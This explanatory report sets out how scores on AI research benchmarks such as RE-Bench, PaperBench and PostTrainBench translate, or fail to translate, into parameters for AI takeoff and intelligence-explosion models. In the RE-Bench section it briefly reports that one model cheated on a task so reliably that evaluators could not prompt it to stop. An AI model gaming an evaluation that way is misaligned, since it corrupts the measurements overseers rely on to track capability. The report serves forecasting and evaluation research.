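# Translating AI Research Benchmark Scores into Takeoff Model Parameters

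## What research benchmarks measure and what takeoff models need

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow as AI takes over AI research. Before today's AI systems existed, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might do so faster and faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. Forecasters have since turned that argument into simulations with adjustable parameters. The most important parameters are the share of AI research that AI can do, how much faster research goes as a result, and when AI reaches milestones such as the full automation of coding.

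Research-automation benchmarks look like the natural source for those parameters. Each is a set of scored AI research tasks, such as training a model, speeding up code or replicating a paper. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists PaperBench, RE-Bench and MLE-bench as examples, and distinguishes them from two other measurements by METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's uplift studies measure how much more productive people become with AI tools.

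However, a benchmark score cannot be entered directly into a takeoff model, because the units do not match. A score of 60% means that a system earned 60% of the points on a fixed list of tasks, with a fixed grader and usually a fixed time limit. It does not mean that AI can do 60% of a laboratory's research, let alone that research goes 60% faster.

The mismatch also matters for AI companies' safety frameworks, which tie precautions to levels of capability. Many of these frameworks cover research automation, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives some of the wording. Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which means doubling the pace. Google DeepMind has a critical capability level for machine-learning research and recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Benchmark scores don't directly show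 whether either threshold has been reached.

### The conversion chain

Converting a benchmark score into a takeoff parameter takes several steps, and each needs evidence that the benchmark does not provide. The steps go from score to labor equivalent, then to automated share, coding uplift, research uplift and finally milestone date.

- From score to labor equivalent: the labor equivalent is the amount of skilled human work that would produce the same result as the AI system. Finding it requires people to attempt the same tasks while someone records their hours.
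- From labor equivalent to automated share: the automated share is the fraction of a kind of work, usually weighted by human hours, that AI can do in place of people. Benchmark designers pick tasks that are self-contained and easy to grade, and much of a researcher's week is neither.
- From automated share to coding uplift: coding uplift is how many times faster the coding part of AI research goes with AI than without it. It depends heavily on the coding that people still have to do themselves.
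- From coding uplift to research uplift: research uplift is how many times faster AI software progress goes with AI than without it. Research needs more than code, so this number is normally much smaller than the coding uplift.
- From research uplift to milestone date: faster research brings forward the day on which AI reaches a given capability. To calculate the date a modeler also needs the growth of computing power and some account of how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out.

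Research uplift is smaller than coding uplift mostly because research also depends on experiment compute and research taste. Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory spends on running experiments, and research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide software research into selecting and implementing experiments. They estimate that an AI that made writing code about 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster. People would still wait for experiments to run, argue about what the results mean and decide what to try next.

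Researchers disagree about how much automation can speed up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites Eth and Davidson, who explore the possibility that software progress alone could keep accelerating, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone would probably not accelerate AI progress. Ho and Whitfill find problems with both the existing data and the models. Benchmark results don't settle the disagreement, because it concerns what happens after AI can do the work.

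Most of the models measure capability in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For example, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, suggests that one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Better algorithms and more chips then count in the same unit, and a modeler can plot any benchmark score against it. The unit also shows why the chain forms a loop, since research uplift improves software, better software raises effective compute, and higher effective compute raises the next system's score. Extrapolating scores over calendar time leaves out the acceleration that takeoff models are meant to calculate.

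### The milestones

Takeoff models mark AI progress with milestones whose names are easier to confuse than their definitions. The milestones below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and from its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025.

| Milestone | Model | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | With 5% of its compute budget, a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. |
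| Automated coder | AI Futures Model | AI can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. With 5% of the project's compute for running the AI, and no human coders, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | AI does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies. |
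| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Model | AI can fully automate AI research. Its research taste equals that of a staff on which everyone is as good as the top researcher. |

"Coding" in these definitions includes implementing an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth the compute. A superhuman coder may therefore still need people to direct it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite scientists to manage large teams of such agents.

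One of the two coding milestones requires 30 times as many agents as the project has human researchers, each working at 30 times the speed of a top coder, which is equivalent to 900 top coders per researcher. The other, the automated coder, only has to match the output of the project's existing coders. The automated coder should therefore come first, and the two milestones need separate forecasts.

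A success rate alone cannot show that a system meets any of these definitions. A superhuman coder has to be fast and cheap as well as correct, so a benchmark run would have to record time and running cost along with the score. It would also have to compare the system with top engineers, whereas many benchmarks use competent ones.

The automated coder has become a common starting point for takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast laboratories should proceed when they do not know how quickly safety work will produce results, adopts the AI Futures Project's takeoff period, which runs from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project estimates that this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a laboratory keeps its usual allocation of compute and faces no regulation.

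### Davidson's model and GATE: a distance in effective compute

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing their workflows, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

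The main input is the effective FLOP gap, his term for how many times more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and he finds anything from one to eight orders plausible. In his central scenario, training AI that can perform 20% of tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can perform all of them would take 10^36.

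Takeoff time is then roughly distance divided by speed. Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year from human investment alone, so crossing the distance would take eight years. His Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the economy and of hardware and software research, adds further bottlenecks and the work that AI contributes. With his best-guess inputs, the takeoff time falls to five years. When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, the median is about three years.

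Benchmarks are a small part of Davidson's evidence for the gap. He noted that, on the trend at the time, language models would solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. He guessed that the gap across the economy would be wider, because economic tasks vary more than test questions. His other evidence was no firmer. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude in total, might cross the gap. Extrapolating from brain size and IQ gave him an estimate of about two orders of magnitude.

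Davidson's benchmark comparison used the spacing between benchmarks along the compute axis, so a single high score contributes almost nothing to his main input. A benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard contributes more, because a modeler can see how much effective compute separates the first successes from the last.

A research benchmark doesn't measure two other parts of Davidson's definition. The first is computing power. He distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it, and automation requires enough computing power to run a copy for every person whose work the AI takes over. The second is the tasks' economic weights, which have to come from another source. Davidson's tasks also span the whole economy, and he assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate. By the time AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it might already do 40% of those in hardware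 and software research. A modeler who used a research benchmark to estimate when AI reaches 20% of economic tasks would therefore put the date too early.

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025) on the same foundation. The model traces investment in AI through to automation and economic growth, and back again to investment. Its automation rule has only three parameters, so it is easy to see what a benchmark would have to deliver. They are the share of tasks already automated (f₀), the effective compute at which AI can do essentially all tasks (T), and the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude (Δ). While the best system's effective compute C is below T/10^Δ the automated share stays at f₀, and above T it is 1. In between it rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

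f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

Davidson's central values are 10^36 for T, 4 for Δ and 20% for f₀. With these values, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share, which is 40% at 10^33, 60% at 10^34 and 80% at 10^35. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase adds only 10 points.

Epoch sets f₀ to the value at which the model's spending on compute matches the share of GDP that actually goes to computing, without using any test of capability. A benchmark could more plausibly inform the slope. Epoch notes that any other function from compute to automation could replace the straight line, so in principle a modeler could fit a curve to benchmark results and use that instead. But GATE represents all the labor in the economy as a fixed list of tasks, and AI research is a tiny part of that list, so research benchmarks would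 leave most of it uncovered.

GATE also contains a labor equivalent, called "digital workers", which is the number of people needed to do as much of a task as an AI system does with a given amount of runtime compute. In the model, a system can handle tasks somewhat beyond its training by using more compute at runtime, up to a limit. A score from a run with a very large compute budget is therefore good evidence about which tasks are feasible. It is little help in estimating how many digital workers a laboratory could afford, because that estimate requires the cost per task.

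### AI 2027: milestones with multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast takeoff from one milestone to the next, rather than over a distance in effective compute. They assign each milestone an "AI R&D progress multiplier", their name for research uplift. The multiplier is 5 if one week with post-2024 AI produces as much software progress as five weeks without any. They assign 5 to the superhuman coder, 25 to the superhuman AI researcher, 250 to the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 to general superintelligence.

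They also estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional hardware. They give a 15% chance that going from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be good enough. Otherwise, their median is four years. That work would take about ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, and about two months at 25. Their simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 5 to 25, and its median is 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

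A coding benchmark could directly inform only one of these inputs, the starting point, which is the arrival of a superhuman coder. The multipliers come from reasoning about the research process and from surveys of AI researchers, and the human-only times are judgments. In December 2025, the forecast's web page gained a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

A modeler might mistake a system that matches good engineers on a coding benchmark for a superhuman coder and enter a research uplift of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned that number to a system with 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. A system that only matches engineers lies somewhere between the present and the superhuman coder milestone, so its multiplier depends entirely on the method of interpolation.

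### The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model: automation curves

The AI Futures Model reuses a curve that links effective compute to the share of work automated, and applies it to coding within AI research. The curve is logistic, or S-shaped, so it rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Two anchors fix its position and steepness. The first is the effective compute at which the share reaches 100%, a milestone called the automated coder. The modelers estimate it by extrapolating METR's coding time horizon to a length they consider sufficient for replacing a whole coding staff. Even they disagree about that length, with suggestions ranging from a month of human work to more than a century. The second anchor is an estimate of present-day coding uplift, which has to come from outside the benchmark.

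METR's task suite enters the model only in setting the requirement for the automated coder. A machine-learning engineering benchmark could also be used to set that requirement if its results extended far enough. Research taste has separate parameters, which the modelers estimate from how quickly AI systems have passed through the range of human skill on other measures. A benchmark on which systems choose among experiments could help estimate these parameters, but a score for implementing experiments that somebody else designed does not.

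Thomas Kwa thought this arrangement relied too heavily on the time horizon, and he proposed an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and says that changing just one, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters, no time horizon and no separate track for research taste. He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves.

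Two quantities in Kwa's model are within reach of a benchmark: the share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate, and the "automation velocity" v at which that share rises with effective compute. One can write his curve as

f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / E)^v)

where E is the best system's effective compute and E½ is the level at which AI can automate half of the tasks. Kwa guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He expresses v through its inverse, which he puts between 1.5 and 4.2, so that moving from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If 1/v is 2.3, inside his range, the factor is ten. A further tenfold increase brings the share to 88%, and another to 95%. It never reaches 100%, an assumption that Kwa makes deliberately in order to be conservative.

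Kwa's curve and GATE's line can agree in the middle of the range but diverge near full automation, where the difference matters most, so benchmark results from the middle cannot show which shape is right. If both start at 80% automation with the example values above, another tenfold increase in effective compute completes automation in GATE but leaves people with 8% of the tasks on Kwa's curve. That 8% has a large effect on research uplift because the work left to people limits the speedup.

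The curves also imply different increases in effective compute. Kwa's range for v implies that going from 20% to 99% of tasks automated takes about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude, while Davidson's range for going from 20% to 100% is 1 to 8. The comparison is loose because Davidson counts tasks across the economy and Kwa counts tasks in AI research, which should be easier to automate. Even so, Kwa's more recent guesses do not imply a smaller increase.

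METR's note is unusually specific about how to measure both quantities. To estimate the present value of f, Kwa suggests using transcripts of coding agents doing realistic work. One automated judge would decide whether the agent succeeded, and another, calibrated on tasks of known length, would rate the difficulty. He also suggests randomized trials of uplift, or asking lab employees how much faster they work with AI. To estimate v, he suggests repeated uplift studies, or giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones. Another option is to guess the distribution of real tasks and combine it with time horizons, perhaps correcting for the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones.

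Hardly any of these proposals use fixed benchmarks, though such benchmarks are better suited to estimating how fast f rises than to estimating its level. Laboratories test successive models on the same tasks, which produces the series of comparable scores needed to estimate a rate of increase. The choice of tasks matters far more for estimating the level of f, and benchmark designers did not choose theirs to represent how a laboratory's working hours are spent. Kwa names the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasts of this kind.

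### Davidson and Houlden: after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts when AI already does all AI research, the point the other models build up to. It describes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the supply of hardware stays fixed. The model does not need the automated share of research as an input, because that share is always 100%. Its inputs are the speedup at the moment of full automation, the returns to further software research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

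Entering today's benchmark score as that initial speedup is a category error, because no current result describes a laboratory without human researchers. Benchmarks can instead help estimate the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden judge these returns largely from trends in efficiency, that is, from how much less compute AI systems need each year for the same performance. A fixed benchmark score can define "the same performance", and the researcher then measures the compute needed to reach it. The AI Futures modelers prefer to judge the prospects of an explosion by how fast AI research taste improves, which requires a different kind of test.

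### Choosing the quantity first

Before converting a score, a modeler has to decide which quantity it will help estimate, because that determines what other data to collect. Estimating the automated share today requires human completion times for every task and weights that reflect how researchers spend their hours. For the rate of increase, or for Davidson's gap, the modeler needs results from many systems and an estimate of each one's effective compute. Assessing a milestone such as the superhuman coder requires data on speed, cost and performance relative to the best engineers. To study software efficiency, the modeler needs to know how much compute it takes to reach the same score each year.

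A benchmark can be badly wrong for one of these purposes and still be useful for another. Suppose a system scores 80% on a benchmark, but a separate study finds that AI can automate only 30% of the corresponding work in a laboratory. Using 80% as f would overstate automation by 50 percentage points. But on Kwa's curve, with 1/v at 2.3, the two figures are compatible if the real tasks need about 170 times as much effective compute as the benchmark tasks. If that factor stays constant across generations of systems, the benchmark still gives the right v.

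The choice also avoids counting the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Model uses present coding uplift to set the lower part of its curve and a benchmark trend to set the top. If both came from the same benchmark, the curve would fit perfectly, but any bias in the benchmark's tasks would shift both parts, and no independent measurement would reveal it.

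## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

After deciding which quantity to estimate, a modeler chooses a benchmark to take the evidence from. A score of 60% can mean quite different things on two benchmarks, even for the same AI system. To interpret the score, the modeler has to know what the tasks are, what one point stands for, and which people attempted the same work and for how long. The modeler also has to know how much time and computing power the system had, and how high a score can go.

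*RE-Bench*, from METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. Two other well-known suites come from OpenAI. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools by themselves, can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML from scratch. *CORE-Bench* (2024) covers a narrower skill, rerunning a published study from the code and data supplied with it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns a public race to train a small language model into 19 tasks. The most useful recent addition is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can do post-training,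 the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

| Suite | Tasks | Unit | Human comparison | Meaning of 1 or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering problems | Improvement over a starting solution | People working for up to 8 hours | Equal to the reference solution; higher scores are possible |
| MLE-bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | Share of competitions with a medal | Kaggle leaderboards | A medal in every competition |
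| PaperBench | 20 papers, 8,316 requirements | Weighted share of requirements met | Machine-learning PhDs, on a subset | Every requirement met |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 studies to rerun | Share of tasks answered correctly | None in the score | Every task correct |
| Speedrunning benchmark | 19 steps between speed records | Share of the human speedup recovered | The next human record | Equal to the next record |
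| PostTrainBench | 28 pairings of a model and a test | Weighted average of test scores | Models post-trained by their developers (51.1%) | A perfect score on every test |

### Normalized scores: RE-Bench and the speedruns

The RE-Bench problems resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. Each has an objective scoring function and a starting solution that works but leaves room for improvement. Because the seven problems use different scales, METR normalizes the results. In its simplest form the calculation is

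s = (x − x₀) / (x_ref − x₀)

where x is the agent's result, x₀ is the result of the starting solution and x_ref is the result of a reference solution by a human expert. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference.

The choice of scale for x affects the answer. One RE-Bench problem is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Measured in seconds saved, the model's improvement is 1.23 times the human one (253 / 206). Measured in logarithms of the running time, which treat each halving as equally valuable, it is 1.60 times. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of the two running times (94 / 47).

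RE-Bench's main advantage for a modeler is that people attempted the problems under time limits. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, gives a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Quadrupling the time raised the median score more than fivefold, so scores are not proportional to labor. But the two medians give a modeler two points on a curve from hours to scores, which most suites lack.

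Scores can also go well above 1. Lifland and Jurkovic average METR's estimated ceilings for the individual problems and get 1.67. They treat 1.5 as a safe ceiling and judge it to be roughly the average level of the best human on each problem. About 95% of human runs score below 1.5, and the 90th percentile is around 1.22. They exclude two of the seven problems, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated so reliably that METR had not found a prompt to stop it. A modeler should therefore check whether a quoted RE-Bench average covers five problems or seven.

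When Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in April 2025, the best score was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation, and 1.04 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. If Google DeepMind normalized its results as METR did, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat more than 90% of the human runs. Yet Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the alert threshold for its critical capability levels in machine-learning research.

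Gemini 3 Pro looks much weaker in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset, which uses METR's public run logs and classifies each run as a success or a failure. It succeeds in 35% of runs, compared with 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro's 35% success rate need not contradict its normalized average of 1.04. One excellent result can offset several poor ones in an average, but it counts as only one success in a success rate, which also depends on METR's threshold for success. The two evaluations may also have used different scaffolds and time limits. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.04 with Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 97% would therefore make the two models look about equally good, despite the large gap between their success rates.

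Seven problems are also too few to rank the models reliably. In the Stanford data, GPT-5.3-Codex has a success rate of 25%, while the older GPT-5 has 38%. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models got worse at research engineering.

The speedrunning benchmark also uses a normalized unit, the fraction of the human speedup that an agent recovers. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a model of GPT-2's quality in the shortest time. For each task, the agent gets the training script of one record and tries to reach the speed of the next. It can also get hints, which range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. If one record is 10 minutes and the next is 9, an agent whose script takes 9.54 minutes has recovered 46% of the human speedup. The best result that Rank and colleagues quote for the benchmark is also 46%, from agents with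 hints. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that agents had difficulty reimplementing known innovations even with detailed hints.

These tasks are close to the work of improving how language models train, and each run is short by design. However, nobody recorded how long the volunteers worked on each record, so a recovery rate of 46% can't be converted into hours of human work without a separate study. With hints, the idea comes from somebody else, so the score is evidence about coding rather than research taste.

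*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses a similar scale, but its final scores only run from 0 to 1. It covers 36 tasks from a suite called AutoLab, including 15 in system optimization, seven in model development and four in programming graphics processors. Each task has a deliberately suboptimal starting program, an expert's reference solution and a time limit. A modeler interested in superhuman milestones needs to know how far a system exceeds the reference, which RE-Bench scores can show but a scale capped at 1 cannot.

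### Post-training: PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small base language model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centers. It gets no starter code or training data. The agent may use any method to raise the model's score on the test, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions, alter the grading code or submit a different model. Rank and colleagues pair four base models of up to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (writing correct calls to software tools), creative writing and medical advice.

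The headline number is a weighted average over the tests. The weight of each test i is proportional to

w_i = 1 / (s_i,instruct − s_i,base)

where s_i,base is the score of the untrained models and s_i,instruct is the score of the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. The formula gives a harder test more weight per point. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the developers' versions are 27.5 points above the base models, and on the function-calling test they are 83.5 points above, so a point on AIME counts for about three times as much.

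The weights also make the headline number easy to convert. Closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points. The base models score 7.5% overall and the developers' versions 51.1%, so one can calculate the average fraction of the gap that an agent closes:

g = (score − 7.5) / 43.6

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the March 2026 paper, at 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5, at 17.1%, closed 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 9.9%, closed about 6%. The best score in the later conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* is 27.9%, which closes 47% of the gap.

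Not all of this is skill at post-training. Base models often fail these tests because they give answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues found that the base models scored 18.1% with no further training when the prompt contained a few worked examples, which is equivalent to closing 24% of the gap. The researchers expect the climb to about 30% to be relatively easy, since teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers may be enough. They expect reaching and passing 50% to be harder, because it probably requires techniques such as reinforcement learning or distillation from stronger models. A modeler who fits a straight line through the early scores would miss that change in difficulty.

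Function calling accounts for an unusually large share of Opus 4.6's total improvement, more than a third. Opus 4.6 raised the base models' score on that test from 1.5% to 75.9%. On creative writing, its versions scored only 7.8%, compared with 70.2% for the developers' versions.

Newer models score considerably higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The base model scores 4.5%, and its developer's version scores 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, closing about 79% of that gap, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, closing 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's version on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but scored far lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). These scores are for a single base model, so they do not belong on the same trend line as the averages over four.

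The developers' versions are hard to use as a human baseline. Teams of experts produced them with thousands of GPU hours, whereas each agent had ten. But the teams were trying to make good general assistants, and the agent only had to do well on one test. An agent that exceeds 51.1% will have outdone the developers at a narrower job with far less computing power. That would be impressive, but a modeler could not work out from it how many hours of an engineer's work the agent had replaced.

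### Medal rates: MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues score agents on MLE-bench by the share of competitions in which their entry would have won at least a bronze medal. *AutoMLGen* (2025) explains that engineers selected the 75 competitions from 586 candidates and that agents have 24 hours for each. The agent prepares the data, trains models and submits a file of predictions.

Medals are awarded by rank, so the work needed to win one depends on the other teams. A bronze requires excellent work if a competition attracted many strong teams, but an ordinary solution may be enough if few people took it seriously. In a crowded competition, a tiny improvement in accuracy can also lift an entry past dozens of teams. The medal rate therefore depends on who entered the contests years ago, and it does not measure how much better or worse the agent did than those entrants.

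The comparison with people is also less exact than it appears. The benchmark's creators had to divide the data into new training and test sets, so agents and human competitors are not graded on exactly the same examples. Leaderboards record final positions, not hours of work. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives the benchmark's three difficulty levels in human time: under 2 hours, 2 to 10 hours, and over 10 hours. These broad bands are helpful, but they describe whole competitions and do not show what a person would have achieved after each hour.

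*The FM Agent* (2025) reports 22 competitions in the easy group (also circulated separately as "Lite"), 38 in the middle group and 15 in the hard group. An agent that won medals in 60% of the easy competitions and no others would have a medal rate of 60% on Lite but less than 18% on the full benchmark. Published medal rates are comparable only if they cover the same set of competitions.

The first result was 16.9%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview in October 2024. Rank and colleagues cite 2025 work in which a more elaborate scaffold reached up to 47%. Both results predate the current generation of models and are useful mainly for showing a historical trend.

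*The FM Agent* interprets its agent's high rate of gold medals as a sign that it can outperform most human machine-learning researchers in specific, complex tasks. The medals support a weaker conclusion, because they compare the agent with people who enter Kaggle contests. *FML-bench* (2025) also objects that the emphasis on managing data pipelines and formatting submissions may draw attention away from core machine-learning understanding. This matters less for estimating coding uplift than for estimating algorithmic progress. Even so, few people at a frontier laboratory spend most of their time tuning classifiers on a fixed table of data.

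### Rubrics and reproduced results: PaperBench and CORE-Bench

To replicate a PaperBench paper, an agent has to understand its contributions, write the code from scratch and run the experiments. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into a tree of smaller requirements, averaging about 416 per paper. Each requirement at the bottom of the tree either passes or fails, and the score is the weighted share that pass.

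Partial credit is informative, but an agent can earn it without replicating the paper. Suppose a rubric gives half its weight to writing the code, a fifth to running it and three tenths to matching the paper's results. An agent that writes all the code correctly but never gets the experiments to run would score 50%, and a researcher who needed the paper's result would still not have it. An average score of 50% could also come from fully replicating half the papers and earning no credit on the rest, which would be far more useful to the researcher.

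A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks only the code. The agent doesn't have to run anything or reproduce any result, so the agent in the example above would score 100% instead of 50%. Quoting a Code-Dev result as a "PaperBench score" can greatly exaggerate how much of a replication an agent completed. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev, graded by the language model o3-mini. It also limits runs to one hour, because PaperBench's two standard agents had improved little after that point.

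The best agent in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, a score that is now out of date. Starace and colleagues also recruited machine learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers, and the models of early 2025 did not outperform them. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends reproduction to other scientific disciplines, which is interesting for science in general but makes the tasks less like an AI lab's own research.

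CORE-Bench leaves out the hardest part of PaperBench, writing the code, because each paper's authors have already done it. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. On the Hard level, an agent gets the code, the data and the README file, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The papers come from CodeOcean, a platform for executable research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this source favors projects that were already reproducible. Outside such platforms, reproduction fails more than half the time in some fields, even with the original data and code.

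The first version of CORE-Bench's own agent scored 60% on the easiest level in 2024. By 2026, scores on the Hard level were close to the maximum. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced version 1.1, a corrected set of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 39 right in its best configuration, and several configurations of OpenAI's models got 38. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two configurations scored 100%. Differences between leading models' CORE-Bench scores now give almost no evidence of which model is better at research.

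### Comparing the units

Suppose that an agent scores 0.6 on RE-Bench, 60% on MLE-bench and 60% on PaperBench. On RE-Bench, it achieved on average 60% of the reference solution's improvement, a little less than the median person achieves in eight hours. On MLE-bench, its entries would have won a medal in 45 of 75 contests. On PaperBench, it met requirements carrying 60% of the weight in the rubrics, but it may not have reproduced any main result. Because the three scores measure different things, their average, also 60%, would be meaningless.

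Equal gains in score can also reflect different amounts of improvement. A 10-point rise in a medal rate may come from small improvements on contests where the agent was just short of the bronze threshold. On a rubric, the same gain could come from meeting many easy requirements or a few difficult ones. A normalized score can keep rising while a medal rate stays the same, because once the agent earns a medal in a contest, further improvement there doesn't raise the medal rate.

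A modeler who only compares successive models on one benchmark can keep the benchmark's own unit, but it still helps to avoid units that depend on a sharp threshold. The success rate of Claude models on RE-Bench rose from 62% to 97% in one generation, but progress could have looked slow if METR had set a higher threshold for success.

### Attempts, scaffolds and budgets

A published score measures a model together with the software and rules of the test. The software, called a scaffold, supplies the model with context, carries out its tool calls and determines what happens next. Changing the scaffold can affect the score as much as replacing the model.

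Nadgir and colleagues show how much a model's score can depend on the scaffold. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, with 100%, and scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 82.1% in the open-source OpenCode. There is no single best scaffold to standardize on, because the same one can raise one model's score and lower another's. Testing only in CORE-Agent would have put GPT-5.4 49 points behind Opus 4.6, although their best configurations were only a few points apart.

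PostTrainBench scores can also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI but 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% of the untrained base models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in Claude Code and OpenCode. Several groups have since built scaffolds specifically for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes some of them, including one that organizes the search for training data as a tree and another that imposes an explicit workflow of planning, training and evaluation. If a trend line mixes those systems with plain models, part of its slope comes from human work on scaffolds for this one benchmark. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* chart shows the scaffold for each run, so readers can separate the two groups.

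Selection is another way to raise a score. In best-of-k selection, the agent makes k attempts and only the best one counts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time if the attempts were independent. Attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. The 0.6 that Lifland and Jurkovic quote for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench relied on best-of-k. In the Stanford data, the same model succeeds in about 3% of runs. The two figures are also scored differently, so best-of-k cannot explain the whole gap, but they give very different impressions of how often the model could be left to solve a research problem unsupervised.

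Whether best-of-k is a fair measure depends on the work. If a laboratory wants a faster program, it can time eight versions and keep the fastest, just as an evaluator would. When the task is to find out why a training run behaves strangely, nobody has a scoring function that identifies the best of eight explanations, so people have to read them, and the calculation should include their time. The k attempts also cost k times as much as one, and take k times as long if they run one after another.

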